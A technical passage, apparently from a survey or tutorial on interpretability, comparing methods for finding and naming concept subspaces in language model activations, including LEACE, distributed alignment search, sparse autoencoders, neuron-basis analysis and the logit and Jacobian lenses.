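1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero.

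The loop ends when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

In our example, the first classifier finds the direction (1, −0.8). Removing it leaves the class averages different enough for a new probe to reach 68% accuracy. The second round of INLP removes the only remaining dimension, so every activation ends up at the same point, even though the concept shifted only one coordinate. Projecting out Δ instead would have made the class averages equal in one step and left the second coordinate intact.

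The number of rounds is therefore a poor estimate of a concept's dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on gender in GloVe word embeddings and concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reported that one projection along the difference in means gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP is still worth understanding because many older studies rely on it, but there is little reason to choose it for new work.

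### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. For any linear classifier with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the expected loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. When those averages are identical, this replacement makes every input the same, so the classifier cannot beat a constant guess. Conversely, any difference between the averages allows some linear classifier to do better.

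This guarantee concerns expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUC, which depends only on rankings. Suppose a score is 1 for 90% of the positive examples and −9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Both classes average 0, yet the AUC is 0.81.

Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. We can derive it for two classes as follows.

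Let r(x) be the edited activation, where r is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). To make the two class averages equal after the edit, the amount we subtract, x − r(x), must be larger by Δ at μ₊ than at μ₋. Coordinate i of this amount has the form g·x + c, so the condition becomes g·Δ = Δᵢ. The constant c that minimizes the average squared edit makes the average edit zero, so the average squared edit is then the variance of g·x, which equals gᵀΣg.

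We therefore need the readout with the smallest variance for a fixed gap between the class averages. This is the problem that LDA solves, so g must be a multiple of w = Σ⁻¹Δ, which has the same direction as S⁻¹Δ. The condition g·Δ = Δᵢ then gives g = Δᵢw/(w·Δ). Putting the coordinates together, with μ as the overall average, we get

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·Δ)] Δ.

The filter determines how much to subtract, and the pattern determines the direction in which to subtract it.

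In our example, LEACE leaves the second coordinate y unchanged and replaces the first with 1 + 0.8(y − 1). Both class averages move to (1, 1). The new first coordinate is the value one would predict from y without knowing the class, so LEACE preserves the relationship between the coordinates. An orthogonal projection that preserves the overall average would set the first coordinate to 1 for every activation. It would move activations by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1.36 for LEACE. Both methods move points horizontally, but LEACE puts them on a slanted line instead of a vertical one, which is why it is called an oblique projection.

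The general procedure works for any number of classes. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they have variance 1 in every direction, then removes the subspace that correlates with the labels, and finally undoes the whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction by ordinary projection is the special case in which the activations are already centred and white.

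LEACE needs only averages and covariances, which a program can update as activations arrive, without storing the activations. It is a good default for removing linearly readable information, but other information about the concept can remain. For example, if the classes have equal averages but different covariances, a non-linear probe can still tell them apart.

Correlated concepts cause a different problem. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* gives the example of a text in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. A verb's number can then be inferred from its identity, even after the number direction has been perfectly removed. An estimator that had to remove all information about number would therefore have to remove the verb's identity too. The paper avoids this by combining the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, independently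 drawn activation, and measuring the information in the recombined activations. Using more varied examples also reduces the problem, because it weakens the correlation in the data.

### Concepts with several classes

With k classes, a researcher can collect the class averages, subtract their mean, and take the principal components of the result. This extends the difference in means, and for two classes it gives the same line. Subtracting the mean is essential because averages that differ along only one axis can otherwise span a whole plane, as (2, 1) and (0, 1) do.

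With more than two classes, LDA gives the leading eigenvectors of S⁻¹S_b, where S_b is the covariance of the class averages. These directions emphasise differences that are large relative to the noise, rather than in absolute terms as the principal components do. Multinomial logistic regression learns one weight vector per class, and Naowarat and colleagues take the span of these vectors as the concept subspace.

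They also include an estimator that uses the covariance between the activations and each class label. Each column of this covariance matrix is a class average minus the overall average, multiplied by the class's frequency. The columns therefore span the same subspace as the centred class averages. LEACE also subtracts vectors that lie in this subspace, and differs only in how it calculates how much to subtract.

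When every class contains the same items, a researcher can also use differences within each item. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems in eleven languages and subtracted each problem's average activation across its translations from the activation for each translation. The principal components of the remainders show how activations vary with language when the problem stays the same. Class averages for eleven languages can give at most ten dimensions, whereas this method can give more.

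### Distributed alignment search

The estimators so far use only activations and labels, so they would give the same answer even if the concept had no effect on the model's output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead uses the model's output to find the subspace.

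DAS starts with a hypothesis, stated as a simple algorithm, about how the model solves a task. One of the algorithm's intermediate variables is the concept of interest. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on a base input and on a source input, and record the activation for each at the chosen site.
2. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those from the source, and rotate back.
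3. Continue the base run from the altered activation, and compare the output with what the algorithm would give if its variable had the source's value.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, without changing the model's weights.

If the columns of U are the k directions that DAS swaps, the altered activation is h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base). The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

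Which direction works better for swapping depends on what the model does next. If the next layer in our example classifies activations by computing x − 0.8y, swapping along (1, −0.8) makes the output match the source's class 95% of the time, compared with 78% for (1, 0). If the next layer uses only x, the rates are 73% for (1, −0.8) and 84% for (1, 0). The activations and labels are the same in both cases, so no estimator that uses only those could distinguish the two models.

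Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that determined whether the objects in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesised that the network first computed whether the objects in each pair were equal. In the first layer of a 16-unit network, the learned rotation reached 100% on the training pairs in the best of three runs, while the best match to groups of individual neurons reached only 73%.

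DAS needs the most compute of these methods, because each training step runs the model and computes gradients through its later layers. It also requires a task with predictable answers. Its optimiser is flexible enough to find directions that change the output but play little part in the model's ordinary computation, so a high score on the training pairs is not enough to show that the model normally uses the subspace.

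The choice of estimator depends mostly on the purpose of the subspace:

| Purpose | First choice | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Move activations along a concept | Difference in means, or principal components of class averages | Examples balanced on other properties |
| Detect a concept in new text | Regularised logistic regression, or LDA | Validation data for setting the regularisation |
| Remove linearly readable information | LEACE | Class averages and a reliable covariance estimate |
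| Find directions that control an output | Distributed alignment search | A hypothesis about the computation, and many model runs |

### Choosing the number of dimensions

After centring, the averages of k classes span at most k − 1 dimensions, because the first k − 1 averages determine the last. A concept with more classes therefore usually needs more dimensions. Two classes need one, and Belrose and colleagues needed 17 to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations. INLP had still not erased the tags completely after removing 360 dimensions.

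The dimension k − 1 is only an upper bound. The averages for the seven days of the week could span six dimensions, but they lie close to a circle, so two dimensions describe most of their structure. A sensible way to choose the dimension is to add directions in order of importance, train a probe on the projection at each size, and stop when validation accuracy no longer improves noticeably. If the aim is to erase the concept, the relevant score is instead how well a new probe predicts it from what is left after the subspace is removed.

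The share of variation that a subspace captures is a weaker guide to how many dimensions to keep, because directions found without language labels can also capture a large share. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, Punglia and colleagues captured 47.9% of the difference between translations with ten dimensions and 74.0% with a hundred, while a random hundred-dimensional subspace captured 2.8%. In GLM-Z1 9B, however, the ten directions of greatest overall variance, computed without language labels, captured 34.6%, compared with 32.8% for the language averages.

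More dimensions can also make an intervention worse. Punglia and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5's mathematics by editing its language subspace, and counted an answer as successful only if it was correct and in the language of the question. A one-dimensional edit raised the success rate from 62.6% without any edit to 64.2%. The ten-dimensional edit with the highest accuracy lowered it to 53.8%, because the model often switched language. This loss of nearly nine points is more informative than the 1.6-point gain, which is small and was the best of 37 configurations, so it may be partly luck.

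DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in the subspace. In the equality task, sizes of 1, 2 and 8 gave accuracies of 88%, 97% and 100%, so the researcher must decide how much of a gain in accuracy justifies a larger subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaces this manual search with a mask that has a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. Training adjusts the mask and the rotation together, so the method learns the size of the subspace in a single run.

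For some concepts, such as speaker identity, the labelled classes are only a sample of all possible classes. Naowarat and colleagues estimated speaker subspaces from recordings of 40 people and found that they transferred poorly to new speakers. Using 1,172 people with the same number of dimensions helped only a little. Adding dimensions, up to 700, kept improving transfer, but the subspace also picked up more information about speech sounds.

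For such concepts, a researcher should collect many classes with fewer examples of each, and choose the number of dimensions using classes held out from the estimation. The researcher should also report how many classes were used in the estimate, since a subspace that separates 40 known speakers is much easier to find than one that separates speakers in general.

For a numerical concept such as latitude, the covariance between the activations and the number replaces Δ, so no classes are needed. This gives one direction for each number in the label. Belrose and colleagues show that LEACE extends to this case, with a guarantee for least-squares regression. A cyclic quantity such as the time of day needs two numbers in its label, its sine and cosine, because a single number would put 23:59 and 00:00 at opposite ends of the scale.

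### Choosing the layer

The standard procedure is to fit the subspace separately at every layer and compare the results on validation data. The comparison score should match the subspace's intended use. Probe accuracy suits a monitor that only reads activations, but for an intervention, each layer's score should measure the model's output after an edit at that layer.

The best layer often differs between these two scores. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although earlier work had found that probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers. When they used INLP instead, the largest effect was at layer 6, but INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so much of that effect may have come from damage to other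 information.

Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. A probe could separate real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the edits that reduced invented answers acted on layers 20–25, using a direction built from the unembedding vectors of typical opening words. This is probably because a concept becomes readable as soon as the model has processed the relevant words, while the model chooses its answer much later. Later layers can also recover the concept from other token positions after an early edit. However, an edit in the last few layers may come too late, because the model has already used the concept to compute something else.

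Probe accuracy may not distinguish between layers. Punglia and colleagues could identify a problem's language with more than 99.7% accuracy at every layer they tested, even after projecting out the estimated language subspace. When scores are this close to the maximum, it is more useful to compare layers on a harder test set or by the effect of an intervention.

Editing several layers requires fitting the edits in order, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the second layer, and fit again. Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 GB in their experiments. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

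## Finding subspaces without labels

Every estimator described so far requires someone to name the concept first. An auditor who suspects a hidden flaw in a model but does not know what it is cannot label examples of it. Other methods start from unlabelled activations or from the model's weights, and the researcher then works out what each direction represents.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) returns the directions along which activations vary most. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Each later component is the unit vector that maximises the same quantity while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones.

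The variance along a direction is a poor guide to its meaning, because it depends on how often a concept appears as well as how far it shifts the activation. A concept present at a share p of the tokens that shifts the activation by a length c adds p(1 − p)c² to the variance along its direction. A concept present at half the tokens with a shift of 2 therefore adds 1, while one present at one token in a thousand with a shift of 10 adds only about 0.1. Unwanted behaviour is often rare, so its direction can rank far below those for punctuation or position in the text when directions are ordered by variance.

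PCA also mixes concepts. Suppose two independent concepts each have variance 1 and unit directions u₁ and u₂ with a cosine of 0.5. The covariance is u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, and its eigenvectors are u₁ + u₂, with variance 1.5, and u₁ − u₂, with variance 0.5. Neither eigenvector matches a concept's direction, though together they span the same plane as u₁ and u₂. PCA therefore works best when the data already isolate the variation of interest, as when Punglia and colleagues compared translations of the same problem.

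### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the requirement of right angles and learns many more directions than the activation has numbers. It relies on the superposition picture, in which each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design:

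1. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), with one strength per dictionary entry. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Column j of W_dec is the direction of dictionary entry j.
3. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over many activations.

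The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, might have 32 times as many entries, or 73,728. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU.

The earlier example of a happy cat shows what the encoder has to learn. "Cat" has the direction (1, 0), "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). If the dictionary contains these two directions, encoder rows of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give strengths of 1 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. A researcher should therefore detect a concept with its encoder row, which is a filter, and steer with its dictionary entry, which is a pattern.

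If an activation lies along a single entry of length 1, at distance a from the origin, the loss for strength z is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak entries, but it also makes the remaining strengths too small by λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a strength becomes zero.

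Sparsity can also merge concepts. Suppose "animal" and "llama" have unit directions at right angles, and a text about a llama activates both. Two separate entries would have strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. One entry pointing halfway between them would have a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The lower-penalty dictionary has a "llama" entry that includes "animal", and an "animal" entry that stays at zero for llamas, so anyone using the "animal" entry as a detector would miss every llama. Researchers call this feature absorption.

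### From dictionary entries to a subspace

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) defines a semantic subspace by choosing a set of dictionary entries. The subspace contains every list of strengths that is zero outside that set. In activation space, the matching subspace is the span of the chosen entries' directions. Because strengths are never negative, the SAE uses only a cone inside that span.

Their example is copyrighted text. They scored each entry by the probability that it is more active on a copyrighted passage than on a general one, and kept the highest-scoring entries. During generation, they set any of these entries to zero when its activation exceeded a threshold. On news articles, this raised Gemma 2 9B's score for avoiding reproduction from 12.9 to 71.7, compared with 64.5 for the best competing method. Accuracy on general exam questions fell from 67.3% to 66.7%.

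The scoring rule can miss rare but specific entries. An entry that is active on 30% of copyrighted passages and on no others scores 0.3, because it is tied at zero the rest of the time, while an entry that is always active and unrelated to copyright scores about 0.5.

Training this dictionary required no labels, but choosing the entries required two labelled collections of text. A researcher can avoid labels altogether by clustering entries with similar directions and treating each cluster as a candidate subspace. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays this way.

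### Tests against known directions and random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare a dictionary with, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 entries each. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had an entry with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, which shows that the directions could be recovered from these activations.

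They then let the frequencies range from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to real data. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Like PCA, an SAE gains most from learning common concepts, because they account for most of the reconstruction error. Missing rare directions is the most worrying of these results for an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour.

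On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It almost matched the trained SAE on the standard tests:

| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
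| A model predicts from a description whether an entry is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A probe on a single entry predicts a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| An edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it sounds. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that point, which is a very large overlap in 2,304 dimensions. When the random directions were completely fixed, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to 0.57–0.62, so training the directions helps. Completely random directions still matched the trained dictionary on the single-entry probe in one setting, where both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of entries, a few will correlate with any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather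 than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

A readable description of an entry is also weak evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

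Dictionaries also differ between training runs, even when the SAEs are trained on the same data, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025. A likely reason is that the problem of finding a sparse dictionary can have more than one solution. Korznikov and colleagues cite this to explain why an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true directions. A researcher can check for such differences by training a second SAE with a different random seed and finding each original entry's highest cosine similarity to any entry in the new dictionary. An entry with no close match may still be useful, but it is poor evidence that the model itself has that unit.

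### Comparisons with labelled methods

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with a task people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

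They asked whether a researcher who already has the five classifiers gains anything from adding SAE probes. For each question, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its test score. They chose the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels, which make validation scores unreliable, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

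SAE probes also often generalised worse. One entry, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, a limitation that its description did not indicate.

The choice of baseline can make a method look better than it is. An SAE probe that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the probe could use each entry's maximum over the whole text, it beat them on 19.6% of datasets, but the baselines still used only one token. Giving the baselines a learned way to combine tokens cut this to 8.7%.

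*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering on concepts taken from the published descriptions of SAE entries, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". It sampled 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The labelled methods received 144 examples per concept. A judge model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

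Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference in means at both steering and detecting concepts. Taking the list of concepts from SAE descriptions may favour SAEs, but it can also hurt them, because a feature with a wrong description is tested on a concept it never represented.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the entries, and found that SAEs then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Poor selection and labelling seem to explain much of the earlier gap. But this method uses labels, and a researcher who has labels could also compute a difference in means.

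### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of SAEs reply that dictionaries are for discovery. They argue that a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so SAEs' losses to probes on 113 known tasks are weak evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts no one has looked for.

Kantamneni and colleagues give some support to this reply. An SAE entry seemed to do badly on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When they read the sentences where the entry's output didn't match the label, they found that many of the labels were wrong. The combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. Another entry separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 by responding to punctuation, which showed that the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop.

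Kantamneni and colleagues later reached the same conclusion in both cases with logistic regression, which weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary, though their classifiers needed labelled data. A probe also gives only one direction for a whole dataset, whereas an SAE can break the difference between two classes into several entries that a person can examine separately.

The argument from discovery is sound as long as researchers treat a dictionary entry only as a lead. The results with random dictionaries are still a problem for it, because someone who searches tens of thousands of entries will find persuasive ones by chance. Researchers should therefore write down what the entry is supposed to represent and test that claim on fresh labelled examples. Failing to find an entry for a concept is much weaker evidence, since dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts.

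### Neighbour distance minimisation

An SAE returns single directions, and grouping them into subspaces is a separate step. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) instead splits the whole activation space into multi-dimensional subspaces at once.

This approach starts from the observation that many concepts exclude each other. The previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so a model can store all possible previous tokens in overlapping directions without confusing them. The topic of the text varies separately and often has to be stored at the same time, so it is better stored in directions at right angles to those for the previous token. Each group of mutually exclusive concepts would then have its own subspace. Training a small network with 12 dimensions on two groups of 20 concepts produced this arrangement,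 with each group in a 5-dimensional subspace at right angles to the other.

Neighbour distance minimisation looks for such a split using only activations. It works as follows:

1. Multiply all activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cut the resulting coordinates into blocks.
2. Within each block, find each activation's nearest neighbour among the other activations.
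3. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to the nearest neighbour, summed over blocks.
4. At intervals, measure the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which is how much knowing one tells about the other. Merge any pair above a threshold and continue until no such pair remains.

Nearest neighbours are closer when a block contains exactly one group. If a plane contains three mutually exclusive concepts, every activation's projection onto that plane lies on one of three lines. With 10,000 activations spread over lines of length 1, neighbours are roughly 1/10,000 apart. If the block instead combines one coordinate from this group with one from another group, the points fill an area, and neighbours are about 1/100 apart.

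Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small using two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out the model's internal steps. One task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other is giving an end year later than a start year. The model's steps in these tasks involve known variables, such as the previous token, the position of the repeated name, and the last two digits of the start year. Huang and Hahn replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a run in which the variable was different, and measured the change in output.

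If the method works, nearly all the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. Averaged over five tests, with and without corrections for the subspaces' size and variance, the scores were 0.71 for neighbour distance minimisation, 0.56 for clusters of SAE entries, 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

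Not every result matched the average. Without the corrections, SAE clusters scored higher on the position of the repeated name at layer 8 (0.73 against 0.63) and on the name itself (0.74 against 0.50). Huang and Hahn also report results from the settings that did best on these same tests, which probably raises their score somewhat. A high Gini coefficient shows that a variable's effect is concentrated in one subspace, but that subspace may also contain other information.

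They also searched about a million activations for those with similar projections, to see what the subspaces contain. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces at the same layer each matched texts that shared a different property: the same current token, the same previous token ("under"), a similar position (around the 118th token) and a similar topic (licences and permission).

The test on Qwen2.5 1.5B used prompts with a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the prize's field. The model can copy the false statement or recall "Physics". One 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall, and one 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. This is encouraging, but nobody has worked out the model's internal steps for this task, so the subspaces can't be compared with a known answer.

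The main limitation for auditing is that the subspaces are too large to isolate small concepts. The search started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions and only merged them, so a concept that needs one or two dimensions, such as sentiment, shares its block with other concepts. The method also assumes that subspaces are at right angles to each other. Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces.

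### The model's own neurons

The remaining option is to use units the model already has. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block with thousands of hidden units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The output vectors of a set of neurons therefore span a subspace.

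Unlike the individual coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons are not arbitrary. The MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before that step would change the model's output.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons for three reasons: a neuron often activates on unrelated texts, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Two posts from Anthropic reconsider this approach. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

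In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers, across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it doesn't show that every neuron has only one meaning.

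Neurons are practical to use because they need no training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

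Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would activate on a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text.

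The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Describing one activation in terms of neurons therefore takes longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

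In older work, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image model, better than its neurons did. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons in early image models were hard to interpret mostly because of the models' architecture, and that later improvements made almost all neurons in the last layer of one such model interpretable. If so, the AlexNet result may not carry over to modern models, though much of the evidence on language models is only weeks old.

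Neurons also leave out what attention heads write to the residual stream, so a search limited to neurons can miss a concept that a head copies from an earlier token. Still, neurons and published dictionaries are the easiest places to start with an unfamiliar model, and a concept that appears in both is a more promising candidate for further study than one that appears in only one of them.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it fails |
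|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | A sample of activations | Directions at right angles, in order of variance | Ranks rare concepts low and mixes concepts together |
| Sparse autoencoder | A published dictionary, or a training run on hundreds of millions of tokens | Tens of thousands of directions, which the researcher must still group | Misses rare concepts, merges related ones, and differs between runs |
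| Neighbour distance minimisation | Activations, a training run, and a threshold for merging blocks | A split of the whole space into subspaces at right angles | Puts small concepts in a block with others, and fits badly if concepts are not at right angles |
| The model's own neurons | The weights, and text to run through the model | A fixed output vector for each neuron, and the contexts that activate it | Spreads one fact over many neurons and leaves out what attention heads write |

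## Putting an unknown direction into words

Methods that don't use labels can find a direction without showing what it represents. The oldest way to name a direction is corpus search. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, take the dot product of the direction with the activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest values. If those passages all concern llamas, the obvious guess is that the direction represents llamas.

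Corpus search can find only what the collection contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* that even the best passages may activate a direction weakly, or activate it while being about something else. These passages also show only what activates the direction most strongly, so they might not reveal that a direction strongest on llamas responds to other animals too.

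### Automatic descriptions

A sparse autoencoder has too many entries for people to read passages for each one, so researchers use language models instead. An explainer model receives an entry's top passages, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A judge model uses that description to predict activations in passages the explainer was not given. In the detection test, the judge predicts whether a passage activates the entry at all. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the tokens marked as active really are.

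De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran these tests on 512 dictionary entries for Qwen3.6-27B. When the descriptions were written from corpus passages, the judge accepted 71% of the passages that activated an entry. The descriptions were too narrow to cover the other 29%.

The choice of passages that do not activate the entry matters just as much. Random passages are rarely about animals, so the description "animals" would score well even for an entry that responds only to llamas. A stricter test includes near misses, such as texts about camels, and unusual forms of the concept, such as French texts about llamas. The French texts would reveal an entry that responds to the concept only in English, as the "living room" detector does.

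### The logit lens

Another approach is to find the words that a direction makes the model more likely to produce. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the dot product of the direction with every word's unembedding vector and ranks the words by the result. *U-Space* notes that this assumes the remaining layers pass the activation on unchanged.

Near the end of a model, the direction for a concept roughly matches its unembedding vector, but earlier layers often use other directions for the same concept. Suppose activations have two numbers and a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0). Later layers turn this into (0, 1), which is also the unembedding vector for "spider". At the middle layer, the logit lens computes (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0 and misses the concept.

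### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) corrects for what the later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change δ to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′ then changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes with the j-th number of h. The lens takes four steps:

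1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of ordinary text and compute the Jacobians by backpropagation.
2. Average them over sequences, positions t and later positions t′, which gives one matrix per layer: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U. Row w of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for word w, which we can also write as v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w, where u_w is the word's unembedding vector.
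4. Take the dot product of each v_w with the activation or direction of interest, and sort the words by score.

In the spider example, the later layers rotate the plane by 90 degrees, so J_ℓ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The J-lens vector for "spider" is J_ℓᵀ(0, 1) = (1, 0), and its dot product with the activation is 1.

The full formula also applies the model's final normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and divides the result by its overall size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) folds the gain into the word vectors. The division scales every word's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking.

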